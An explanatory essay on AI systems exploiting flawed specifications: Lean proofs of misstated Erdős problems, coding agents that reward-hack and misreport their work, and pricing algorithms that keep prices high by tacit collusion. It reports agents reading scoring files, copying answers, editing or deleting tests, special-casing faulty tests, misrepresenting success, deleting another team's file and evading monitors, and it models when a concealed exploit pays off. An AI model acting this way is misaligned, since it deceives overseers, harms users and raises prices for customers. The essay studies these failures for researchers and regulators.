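Rounding and sampling are not a concern in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. In the discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, an employee of Harmonic, which makes the AI prover Aristotle, wrote that a proof accepted by Lean leaves no doubt, as long as people have formalised the statement correctly.

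Translating mathematics into Lean can introduce small errors. For instance, Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something else in Lean. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

With Erdős problem 124, the error came earlier, in the statement of the problem. On 30 November 2025, a member of the Lean community's chat reported that Aristotle had proved it unaided. In the thread (Nguyễn, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied 41 minutes later that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got excited. Tao later explained, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that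 hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, which found a proof of the weaker version within hours.

Brown's criterion concerns lists of whole numbers in increasing order. If the list starts with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once. Problem 124 asks about sums of powers of several numbers. Take the powers of 3, 4 and 7, and count 1 once for each:

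1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

The entries before 27 add up to 42, so 27 is well within the limit, and the same holds for every entry in the list. Every positive whole number can therefore be made from these powers. A good student could produce an argument of this kind.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Alexeev believed the Lean version faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website that collects Erdős's problems, so the translation into Lean may not have been at fault. The gap was between the published wording and the problem mathematicians cared about. No deception was involved, and the result was useful because it exposed a flaw experts had missed.

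Tao describes flawed problems of this kind as a new category of easy targets for automated tools. They will be over-represented among the successes. Suppose a prover attempts 1,000 open problems, of which 10 (1%) have a flaw that makes them easy, and it solves all 10 of those and 1% of the rest. About half of its roughly 20 correct proofs will be proofs of the wrong statement. A stronger prover would have a smaller share of such proofs, because it would solve more of the sound problems and the same 10 flawed ones.

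### Who checks the statement

The natural precaution is to write the statement by hand and leave only the proof to the machine. For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev used Aristotle to produce the Lean proof but formalised the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to an account quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. The whole process took two to three hours. This approach works well when the statement is short, because a person has to read only a few lines carefully and can skip the proof, which may be very long.

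Searches for examples need the same care. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on objects that a computer can check exactly, but mathematicians must still design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method of tiling an n by n grid that worked for every n, but scored the programs only on values of n that were perfect squares, such as 36. One program they examined was optimal for every perfect square but erratic for other values of n, even though each check was exact.

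With GPU code, people can rarely write down everything they want. A full statement would have to cover every input size, chip and level of precision that users might need, and speed would still have to be measured. Exact checking can therefore eliminate exploits that rely on rounding, sampling or a judge that is easily fooled, but not exploits that rely on a missing requirement. People can miss an omission even in a short statement, as they did with Problem 124, which takes only a few lines and had three published versions for specialists to compare.

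## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

A coding agent works much like a programmer. It opens files, runs commands, edits code and runs the tests, and repeats this until it decides it has finished. The systems that wrote GPU kernels or searched for polygons mostly just submitted solutions, but an agent can also look around the computer it works on, where it may find the tests, the scoring program or a copy of the answer. People can read its commands and code, so they can usually explain an exploit once they have found it. Finding it is harder because agents do a lot of work and a successful exploit looks like ordinary success.

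### Tests as the reward

Developers make many training tasks out of public software projects. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Find a fault that the project's programmers have already fixed.
2. Copy the whole project and rewind it to just before the fix.
3. Give the agent the report of the fault and ask for a repair.
4. Run tests that fail on the old code and pass with the official fix. If they all pass, the agent earns the reward.

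Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did. Nobody has to judge the repair, so developers can train agents on many such tasks.

Passing the tests is only a proxy for repairing the fault. Tests cover a limited number of inputs, and an agent can write code that checks for those inputs and returns the expected results. It may also be able to edit or delete the tests, or make the program exit early and report success. Training gives these methods the same reward as a real repair.

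An agent can also copy the answer. Most projects use Git, a program that stores past versions of the code, and rewinding a project to before the fix does not delete the later versions. Unless the developers remove them, the official fix is still on the disk. An agent that finds it submits correct code that would pass any held-out test, without having worked out the repair. Gui cites an analysis by the software company Cursor, which found that one leading model had recovered the existing fix in most of the tasks it solved.

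### OpenAI's o3 in 2025

METR tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 used exploits in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench problem, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run. METR thought the rate might be higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring program, but also mentioned that the problems might be harder.

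*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives a simple example from a later test of o3. The model had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain errors in a given period and list the identification numbers attached to them. An honest solution takes about eight steps. o3 took two: it listed the contents of the folder, which included a scoring program file that already contained the numbers, and copied them out. The list was correct, but the benchmark detected the shortcut because it recorded every file the agent opened. When o3 could not access that file, it searched the log properly.

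### Rates in 2026

Thaman's benchmark covers data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs and recovering files. It scores each run twice, first by checking the result against hidden data and then by searching the record of the agent's actions for shortcuts, such as reading the scoring program's files or inventing the output of a step. Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The figures below show the share of runs with an exploit for seven of them.

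| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base network, which DeepSeek then trained mainly on examples of good answers to make V3, and by reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. R1-Zero used far more exploits in all four kinds of task, which suggests that reinforcement learning encourages them, although the later training of the two models also differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning does not make exploits inevitable, because the two Claude models' training also included it and they used no exploits on the standard tasks.

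The harder versions offered the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploits became more common for all 13 models, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when an honest solution is long compared with the shortcut. That may not be the whole explanation, because longer runs also give an agent more chances to come across a shortcut.

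Gui tested whether agents look for the answer even when it is not there. The 20 tasks were repairs to the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed the later versions of the code, cut off the network, and let the agents read files but not change them. Eight models, all from Chinese developers, tried each task three times. Nearly all the models searched for the official fix at some point, in Git's storage or elsewhere on the disk. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and none did on two easy ones, one of which was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline, did nothing that Gui regarded as cheating. For technical reasons, Gui could not test OpenAI's models.

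Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but the study did not examine their training. It also counts attempts, none of which could succeed, and some of the actions it counts may be innocent. For example, an engineer might well list the installed libraries while fixing a bug, as Gui accepts for one task.

In December 2026 the safety-testing company Gray Swan published results for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Averaged over 25 scenarios, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

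Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model that cheated in only one run across all scenarios would score 0.8%, so small differences between the best models mean little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than passing tests without doing the task. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

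The rates also depend heavily on whether a scenario has an honest solution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Gray Swan's results for a language model called Beam, including those from a security exercise in which the agent was allowed to attack only certain systems. The agent broke this rule in none of five runs when it could complete the exercise without doing so, and in four of five when it could not.

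### An instruction that ended the cheating

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, none of which an agent could complete honestly. Each task had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a temperature converter had to turn Celsius into Fahrenheit by the usual formula, but one test expected 100°C to give 210°F instead of 212°F. They instructed the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

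Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or if its program passed the faulty test. They could check this by running the code, without relying on anyone's judgement. They ran each model 120 times.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
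| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

Ozer and Nti then repeated part of the experiment after adding what they describe as one sentence to the instructions. It said that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it, that the agent should leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs, and in 279 they left the test failing and reported it. Under the original instructions, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of comparable runs.

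The models were evidently able to write the honest program. In 97% of the cheating runs, two other models that read the agent's reasoning agreed that it had recognised the conflict between its instructions. But the agents may not have known which instruction to break. The original wording contained two incompatible demands and tied acceptance to the tests, so some agents may have cheated because they guessed wrongly what the user wanted.

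That explanation is incomplete. In 34% of the cheating runs, the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether somebody would notice. The agent clearly explained the conflict in only 30% of the reports. An agent that sincerely believed the user cared most about the tests would have had little reason to leave the conflict out.

The addition may also have worked by changing what counted as success. An honest agent did not meet the condition for acceptance in the original instructions, but the new ones made reporting the conflict a good result. Ozer and Nti did not test the stated priority and the permission to report separately, so their experiment cannot show which made the difference. They added the experiment after seeing the main results and describe it as exploratory.

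Simply forbidding exploits works less well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and told them to solve the challenges legitimately. The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Ozer and Nti's addition told the agent what to do instead and described the exact conflict it was about to meet. Developers can rarely give such specific instructions, because they do not know about most conflicts beforehand. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) introduces a benchmark with planted shortcuts, partly to test whether instructions can prevent exploits that their writers did not anticipate.

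### What a penalty leaves behind

Developers can also train a model with a penalty for every exploit that a monitor detects. This leaves the reward for undetected exploits in place, so training may favour exploits that the monitor misses. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, turns the argument into a simple model in which a successful run earns 1 and a detected exploit earns nothing:

open exploit = 1 − p − k

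concealed exploit = 1 − q − k − c

honest work = (1 − w) × (1 − e)

Here p and q are the chances that the monitor detects each kind of exploit, k is the effort of using one, c is the extra effort a concealed one takes, and e is the effort of honest work. The agent puts the chance that the task has no honest solution at w. "Concealed" means only that the monitor detects the exploit less often, whether or not the agent intends to hide it.

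Suppose that p is 0.8, q is 0.3, k and c are 0.05 each, and e is 0.3.

| Action | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Open exploit | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Concealed exploit | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Honest work, certainly solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Honest work, certainly unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, open exploits always have the highest expected reward. Adding a penalty makes honest work the best option on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve, but a concealed exploit has a higher expected reward once the agent sees more than about a 14% chance that the task is unsolvable. The monitor then flags far fewer runs, so the developer may think the penalty has worked. The monitor would have to detect more than 90% of concealed exploits to make their expected reward lower than that of giving up.

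The calculation assumes that training eventually finds the behaviour that gets the highest reward, as selection did with Ofria's self-copying programs. But in some of Hochberg's simulations, concealed exploits that were very rare at the start did not spread.

Hochberg cites some evidence from a real model. In an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, a model that lost reward whenever a monitor caught it cheating kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. Baker's team concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if the model then performs worse. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag something in training, because a penalty might encourage concealment.

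A lower rate of detected exploits is therefore weak evidence that a model uses fewer exploits, especially if its developer also used the monitor that detects them in training. Hochberg suggests keeping a second monitor out of training. If the first monitor's count falls much further than the second's, the exploits have probably become harder for the first to detect.

Reported cheating rates can also be low because nobody has looked closely. Kouremetis notes that one earlier audit of the same cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of records, and another found it in 3.4% of successful records. Kouremetis examined 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions. The audits covered different models, so closer inspection alone does not explain the difference.

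Yet some models probably do use fewer exploits. In Ozer and Nti's original experiment, the two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. This is better evidence than a monitor finding no exploits, because the researchers could check that the programs contained none and that the reports were accurate. But it applies only to conflicts of this kind in very small programs.

### Why reviewers miss readable exploits

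A coding agent can pass a test without doing the task, and reading the record of every run to check takes people too long. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes 712 runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks, of which 500 passed. The developers had another model read the full record of each passing run, and it flagged 24 as passing without doing the task. These were all on 10 of the 89 tasks. In eight of them, the agent had found the expected answer in plain text in the task's setup files. In another, the agent was working on a damaged database, and the database program deleted a file the agent needed. The agent concluded that recovery was impossible, then found the task's solution on GitHub. Counting the 24 runs as failures lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

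An exploit can also look like careful work. In two of Ozer and Nti's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol made its temperature converter return 210 for 100°C. The model called this a "calibration expectation" in one report and a "compatibility value" in the other, and added in both that all five tests passed. A busy reader might mistake either phrase for a project requirement. In about a third of the cheating runs, the agent disguised the special case in its code as a general rule. The researchers had planned to identify honest reports with a keyword search, which found 95, but the two models that read the reports found 259 that at least partly disclosed the conflict.

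Passing tests are little help to a reviewer if the agent has changed the tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test it had failed to update, then reported the work as complete with a green tick. Anyone who ran the remaining tests would have seen nothing wrong. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but the user would have had to read that reasoning to find out.

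Asking the agent about cheating is not a reliable alternative. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute thinks some of them may have misunderstood what was allowed. Models' answers to hypothetical questions are no more reliable. Before the programming tasks, Ozer and Nti tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 written dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. It never chose the shortcut, but it then cheated in 86% of the programming runs.

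Held-out tests catch programs that work only for the visible inputs. But in *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that these tests did very little to improve the detection of exploits in programming problems, whereas a language model acting as a judge was highly effective in clear cases. Unclear cases remain a problem, as do records that do not mention the exploit. In Thaman's study, models with visible reasoning gave no explicit justification for 28% of their exploits. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm every case of cheating that its automated review found, but warns that the review may have missed others.

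Detecting an exploit may not stop it from spreading if agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before they saw any work by others. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

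### Repairing the task and rewarding honest reports

Developers can prevent most exploits by repairing the task. Thaman hid the scoring program's files, protected them from changes, checked each intermediate step and accepted only complete, correctly formatted results. Averaged over all the models, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of successful runs barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models could evidently do most of these tasks without the shortcuts.

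Repair also avoids the side effect of penalties, because concealing an exploit brings no benefit if the exploit no longer earns a reward. In the example above, an open exploit would earn −0.05 and a concealed one −0.10, both less than giving up. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about. Hochberg notes that if they learn of flaws from their monitors, repairs may also leave behind the exploits that the monitors miss. A repair must also address the right flaw. Protecting the test files would have stopped little of the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment, because most of the agents left the tests alone and changed their own programs to fit the faulty test.

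When a task has no honest solution, developers can reward the agent for saying so. OpenAI is introducing such rewards after its agents broke into the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for benchmark answers. Hochberg reports that OpenAI's graders will also reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking what the task means or stopping without doing harm. Ozer and Nti's results are encouraging, since their agents nearly always reported the conflict once the instructions made this acceptable.

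The difficulty is that an agent could earn the reward by giving up on tasks it could have solved. Hochberg's model therefore has the developer check some of the reports and pay nothing for false ones:

report = r × (1 − s × (1 − w))

where r is the payment for a report and s is the share of reports the developer checks. Take a payment of 0.7 and the same numbers as before:

- With no checks, a report always pays 0.7. Honest work pays less than that unless the task is certainly solvable, so the agent gives up at the slightest doubt.
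- If the developer checks half the reports, a report pays less than a concealed exploit until the agent is about 71% sure that the task is unsolvable. Between 14% and 71%, the exploit still pays best.
- If the developer checks one report in six, honest work pays best below 14% and reporting pays best above it. Concealed exploits never pay best.

More checking also discourages unsure agents from reporting their doubts, so it is not always better. To set the checking rate on this basis, a developer would need to know how often the monitor misses concealed exploits, which is hard to measure.

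Hochberg also assumes that the developer can always tell whether a report is true. Checking is easy when one test contradicts a short specification. But when an agent gives up on a difficult repair to the Linux kernel, the only way to check may be to find somebody who can do it.

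## Pricing programs that keep prices high without an agreement

Pricing programs can exploit a gap between what the law forbids and what lawmakers wanted to prevent, just as a coding agent can exploit a gap in its tests. Competition law forbids rival sellers to agree on prices, because lawmakers want them to compete. But if each seller's program learns by itself to keep prices high, customers may pay nearly as much as they would to a cartel, even though nobody has agreed to anything. The sellers have no reason to complain, because the programs earn them the profit they wanted.

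### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies to agreements that restrain trade. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that it requires a meeting of minds. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement.

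The owners of two petrol stations on the same road can see each other's prices. Each may keep prices high because they expect a cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that it is generally lawful if the firms do not communicate.

Authorities tolerate tacit collusion partly because people seem to be bad at it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a review of laboratory experiments in which it was common with two human sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. (Some newer experiments found more of it in larger groups.)

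### Two sellers and a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs do better, in a simulated market that also makes a convenient example. Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each to supply, and 100 customers arrive in every round. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, it sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

units. The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing.

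| Prices | Units sold, A and B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 and 47 | $22.17 | $22.17 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 and 37 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A charges $1.66, B $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $40.99 | $20.20 |

The competitive price is about $1.47. When both sellers charge it, neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. If both sellers charge $1.92, A can earn an extra $7.24 in a round by cutting its price to $1.66, and it can earn that extra amount every round if B never reacts.

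Now suppose B responds to the cut by charging $1.47 for one round, A does the same, and both then go back to $1.92. A loses $11.58 in the round of low prices. Even if A values a dollar in the next round at only 95 cents, the loss is worth $11.00, which is more than A gained from the cut. Two sellers who expect this response can keep charging $1.92 without discussing it.

### Learning by trial and error

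The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each price in each situation, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit, which makes 3,375 numbers in all. After every round it updated one of them:

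new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and δ is the present value of a dollar earned in the next round, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. Each program usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picked one at random, which it did less often as time went on. It started with no information about demand or its rival, and it could not send messages.

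To measure the result, the researchers calculated

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is measured on a scale from 0% for full competition to 100% for a perfect cartel. Two programs had gains of 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the main experiment they averaged 85%, or about $32 per round for each seller in the example. The gain fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

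The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case, both programs had been charging 1.78. The rival then cut its own price by about 13%, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first made less profit than it would have without the cut.

Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment and found support in two other tests. The profit gain almost disappeared when the programs had no memory, which punishment requires. It fell to 16% when a dollar in the next round counted for only 35 cents, which makes future losses a weak deterrent.

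### Punishment or poor learning

Other economists suspected that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. John Asker and colleagues found that Q-learning programs priced competitively if they also updated their estimates for the prices they had not chosen. Calvano's team replied in the working paper *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

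The most thorough test so far supports the sceptics on punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. Prices again settled well above the competitive level, on average about two-thirds of the way to the monopoly price, and a forced cut again produced a drop and a recovery. The researchers then switched learning off and examined what each program would do in other circumstances:

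- They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which should have pleased its rival. The rival cut its price anyway in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- They traced what would follow from each of the 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the programs would have recovered from any disturbance at all.
- They matched each program with a scripted rival that charged a high price until someone undercut it, and the competitive price for ever after. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it and lost its cooperation for good.
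- They calculated the most profitable reply to each program's partner. It would have raised profits by 17.5% on average.

The last result is the strongest evidence against the punishment explanation. A single price cut followed by a return to the old behaviour was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano's team had found. But a program that planned further ahead could have earned much more by undercutting its partner. The programs kept their prices high because they stopped exploring before discovering this.

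The two teams still disagree about how close the programs were to optimal play. Calvano and colleagues calculated that in about half of their sessions, neither program could have improved on its usual choices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation allowed only one price change at a time. When they trained five more pairs of programs by the original stopping rule, the best reply still gained 10.4%. The sample is small, but the best reply gained in all five pairs.

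The reason a price is high makes no difference to customers, but it could matter a great deal to a regulator. This is because the legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has proposed identifying collusion by strategies that reward and punish rivals. *Learning to Charge More* warns that tests for punishment can miss high prices that arise without it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) likewise argues that pricing programs can reach such prices without threatening each other.

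### Slow learning and simple markets

With typical settings, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on stable strategies. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years. But profits began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation before using it.

Training in advance is of limited help in keeping prices high, because the programs learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. As the programs relearned, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who did not let the programs relearn, found that prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

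The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one. Calvano's team added several complications, one at a time. Halving one seller's costs lowered the profit gain to 76%, and random swings in demand lowered it to between 70% and 80%. Letting a competitor enter and leave at random weakened coordination most, lowering the gain to below 60% and often making price cuts profitable.

It is also unclear how many companies use programs like these. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude at all. Simulations therefore cannot show how often pricing programs collude in practice.

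### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a study by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues of German petrol stations adopting pricing software. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) puts the resulting increase in margins at 9–28%. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in places with two competing stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase.

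If the software had just predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so weaker competition is a more likely explanation for this pattern. But companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and it is impossible to tell from the margins whether the programs punished price cuts, failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable, or did something else. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* makes the same point about field data in general.

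### Language models as sellers

Language models need no long training in a particular market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano's team had used. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

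The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One version added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were substantially higher with the first, which brought the sellers close to monopoly profits. A manager choosing between the two wordings would have had little reason to expect this result.

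In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the wording that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and each seller earned an average of 27.19 per round, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The profit gain was therefore 43% of the difference between competition and monopoly. The newer model still kept prices high, and did so within 300 rounds, which largely resolves the objection about slow learning.

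To investigate why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by almost the same amount. The notes therefore affected prices, but only 239 of the agents' 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, so concern about them probably explains only part of the behaviour.

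The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes. With the wording that led to higher prices, an agent charged about 1 cent less if its competitor had charged 10 cents less in the previous round. With the other wording, the difference was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the response is weak compared with the 13% cuts in Calvano's experiment.

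### What an investigator can inspect

An investigator who obtained one of these programs would find that its objective was profit, which every company is allowed to seek. There would be no messages between the sellers, and, as with a learned defeat device in a car, nobody may have agreed to anything.

The rule that a Q-learning program learns fits on a page. It lists one price for each of the 225 situations, so an investigator can look up what the program would do in any situation. But Calvano and colleagues struggled to describe the rules in general terms. Even when they averaged the rules only over sessions that had ended at the same prices, the only pattern they could recognise was the final prices themselves and lower prices elsewhere.

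Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found no pattern in the tables. When they wrote two punishment rules by hand in tables of the same size, the rules formed clear bands that anyone could interpret, which showed that the format was not the cause. They attribute the disorder in the learned tables to lack of practice. Once the programs had settled on their usual prices, they rarely met most of the other situations, so many entries depended on a few trials or on the starting values. Much of a pricing table may therefore have no method for researchers to discover, unlike the network that added numbers.

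An investigator examining a language model has to deal with the instructions and notes as well as billions of parameters. The model's assurances are weak evidence of how it will set prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no, with an explanation that price-fixing was illegal. Several honest merchants could each receive this answer and still charge high prices.

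### Auditing behaviour

Because reading the rule explains so little, researchers have proposed testing how pricing programs behave. Calvano and colleagues point out that courts could demand a company's program and run it in a simulation of its industry, which they could never do with a human manager. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical audit that would use the data pricing programs already collect to check whether a program's behaviour is plausibly non-collusive.

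Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend their own tests, which include pairing a program with new partners, forcing changes in both directions and running it against scripted rivals. Their results also imply that an auditor has to test competing programs together. A program that keeps prices high with its usual partner may look almost competitive with an unfamiliar one, so a regulator who examined one company's software alone could easily clear it.

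Some of these tests would be difficult outside the laboratory. The researchers could calculate the best reply exactly because there were only 225 situations, but this calculation is impossible for a language model. They also knew the competitive price, whereas a regulator would have to estimate it from costs and demand. If an audit found a problem, separating the programs might help only for a while, because programs that continue to learn can adapt to new partners.

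### Cases in 2025 and 2026

American authorities have so far concentrated on software that competitors share. One example is RealPage's software, which recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025 the company accepted a court settlement that restricts it to rental data at least 12 months old and forbids it to report prices for any area smaller than a state. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and a federal court let a group of states continue their case against RealPage and three landlords.

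Courts have disagreed about similar software. In December 2024 a court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing case against the company Yardi to proceed. Other courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. According to Glad, cases like these depend on whether there was such an agreement.

Glad also said that a language model could become the centre of a conspiracy if competitors know that their confidential data will shape the recommendations it gives to the others. He said every query to such a model leaves a log, so prosecutors may have more evidence than in a traditional cartel. His examples depend on shared data or an understanding between people, so they do not cover two programs that separately learn from public prices, as those in the experiments did.

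The law firm A&O Shearman says in *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* that no court has yet tested criminal charges over pricing algorithms. A 2015 case ended in a plea deal. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* reported that a federal court had blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting.

The EU may also be able to use Article 102 of its treaty, which covers abuse of a dominant position and does not require an agreement. The AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion reports in *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026) that guidelines of 3 September 2026 let regulators treat shared pricing algorithms as evidence that several companies are dominant together. However, the guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors, which a high price alone does not do.

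### Schneier's forecast about tax and finance

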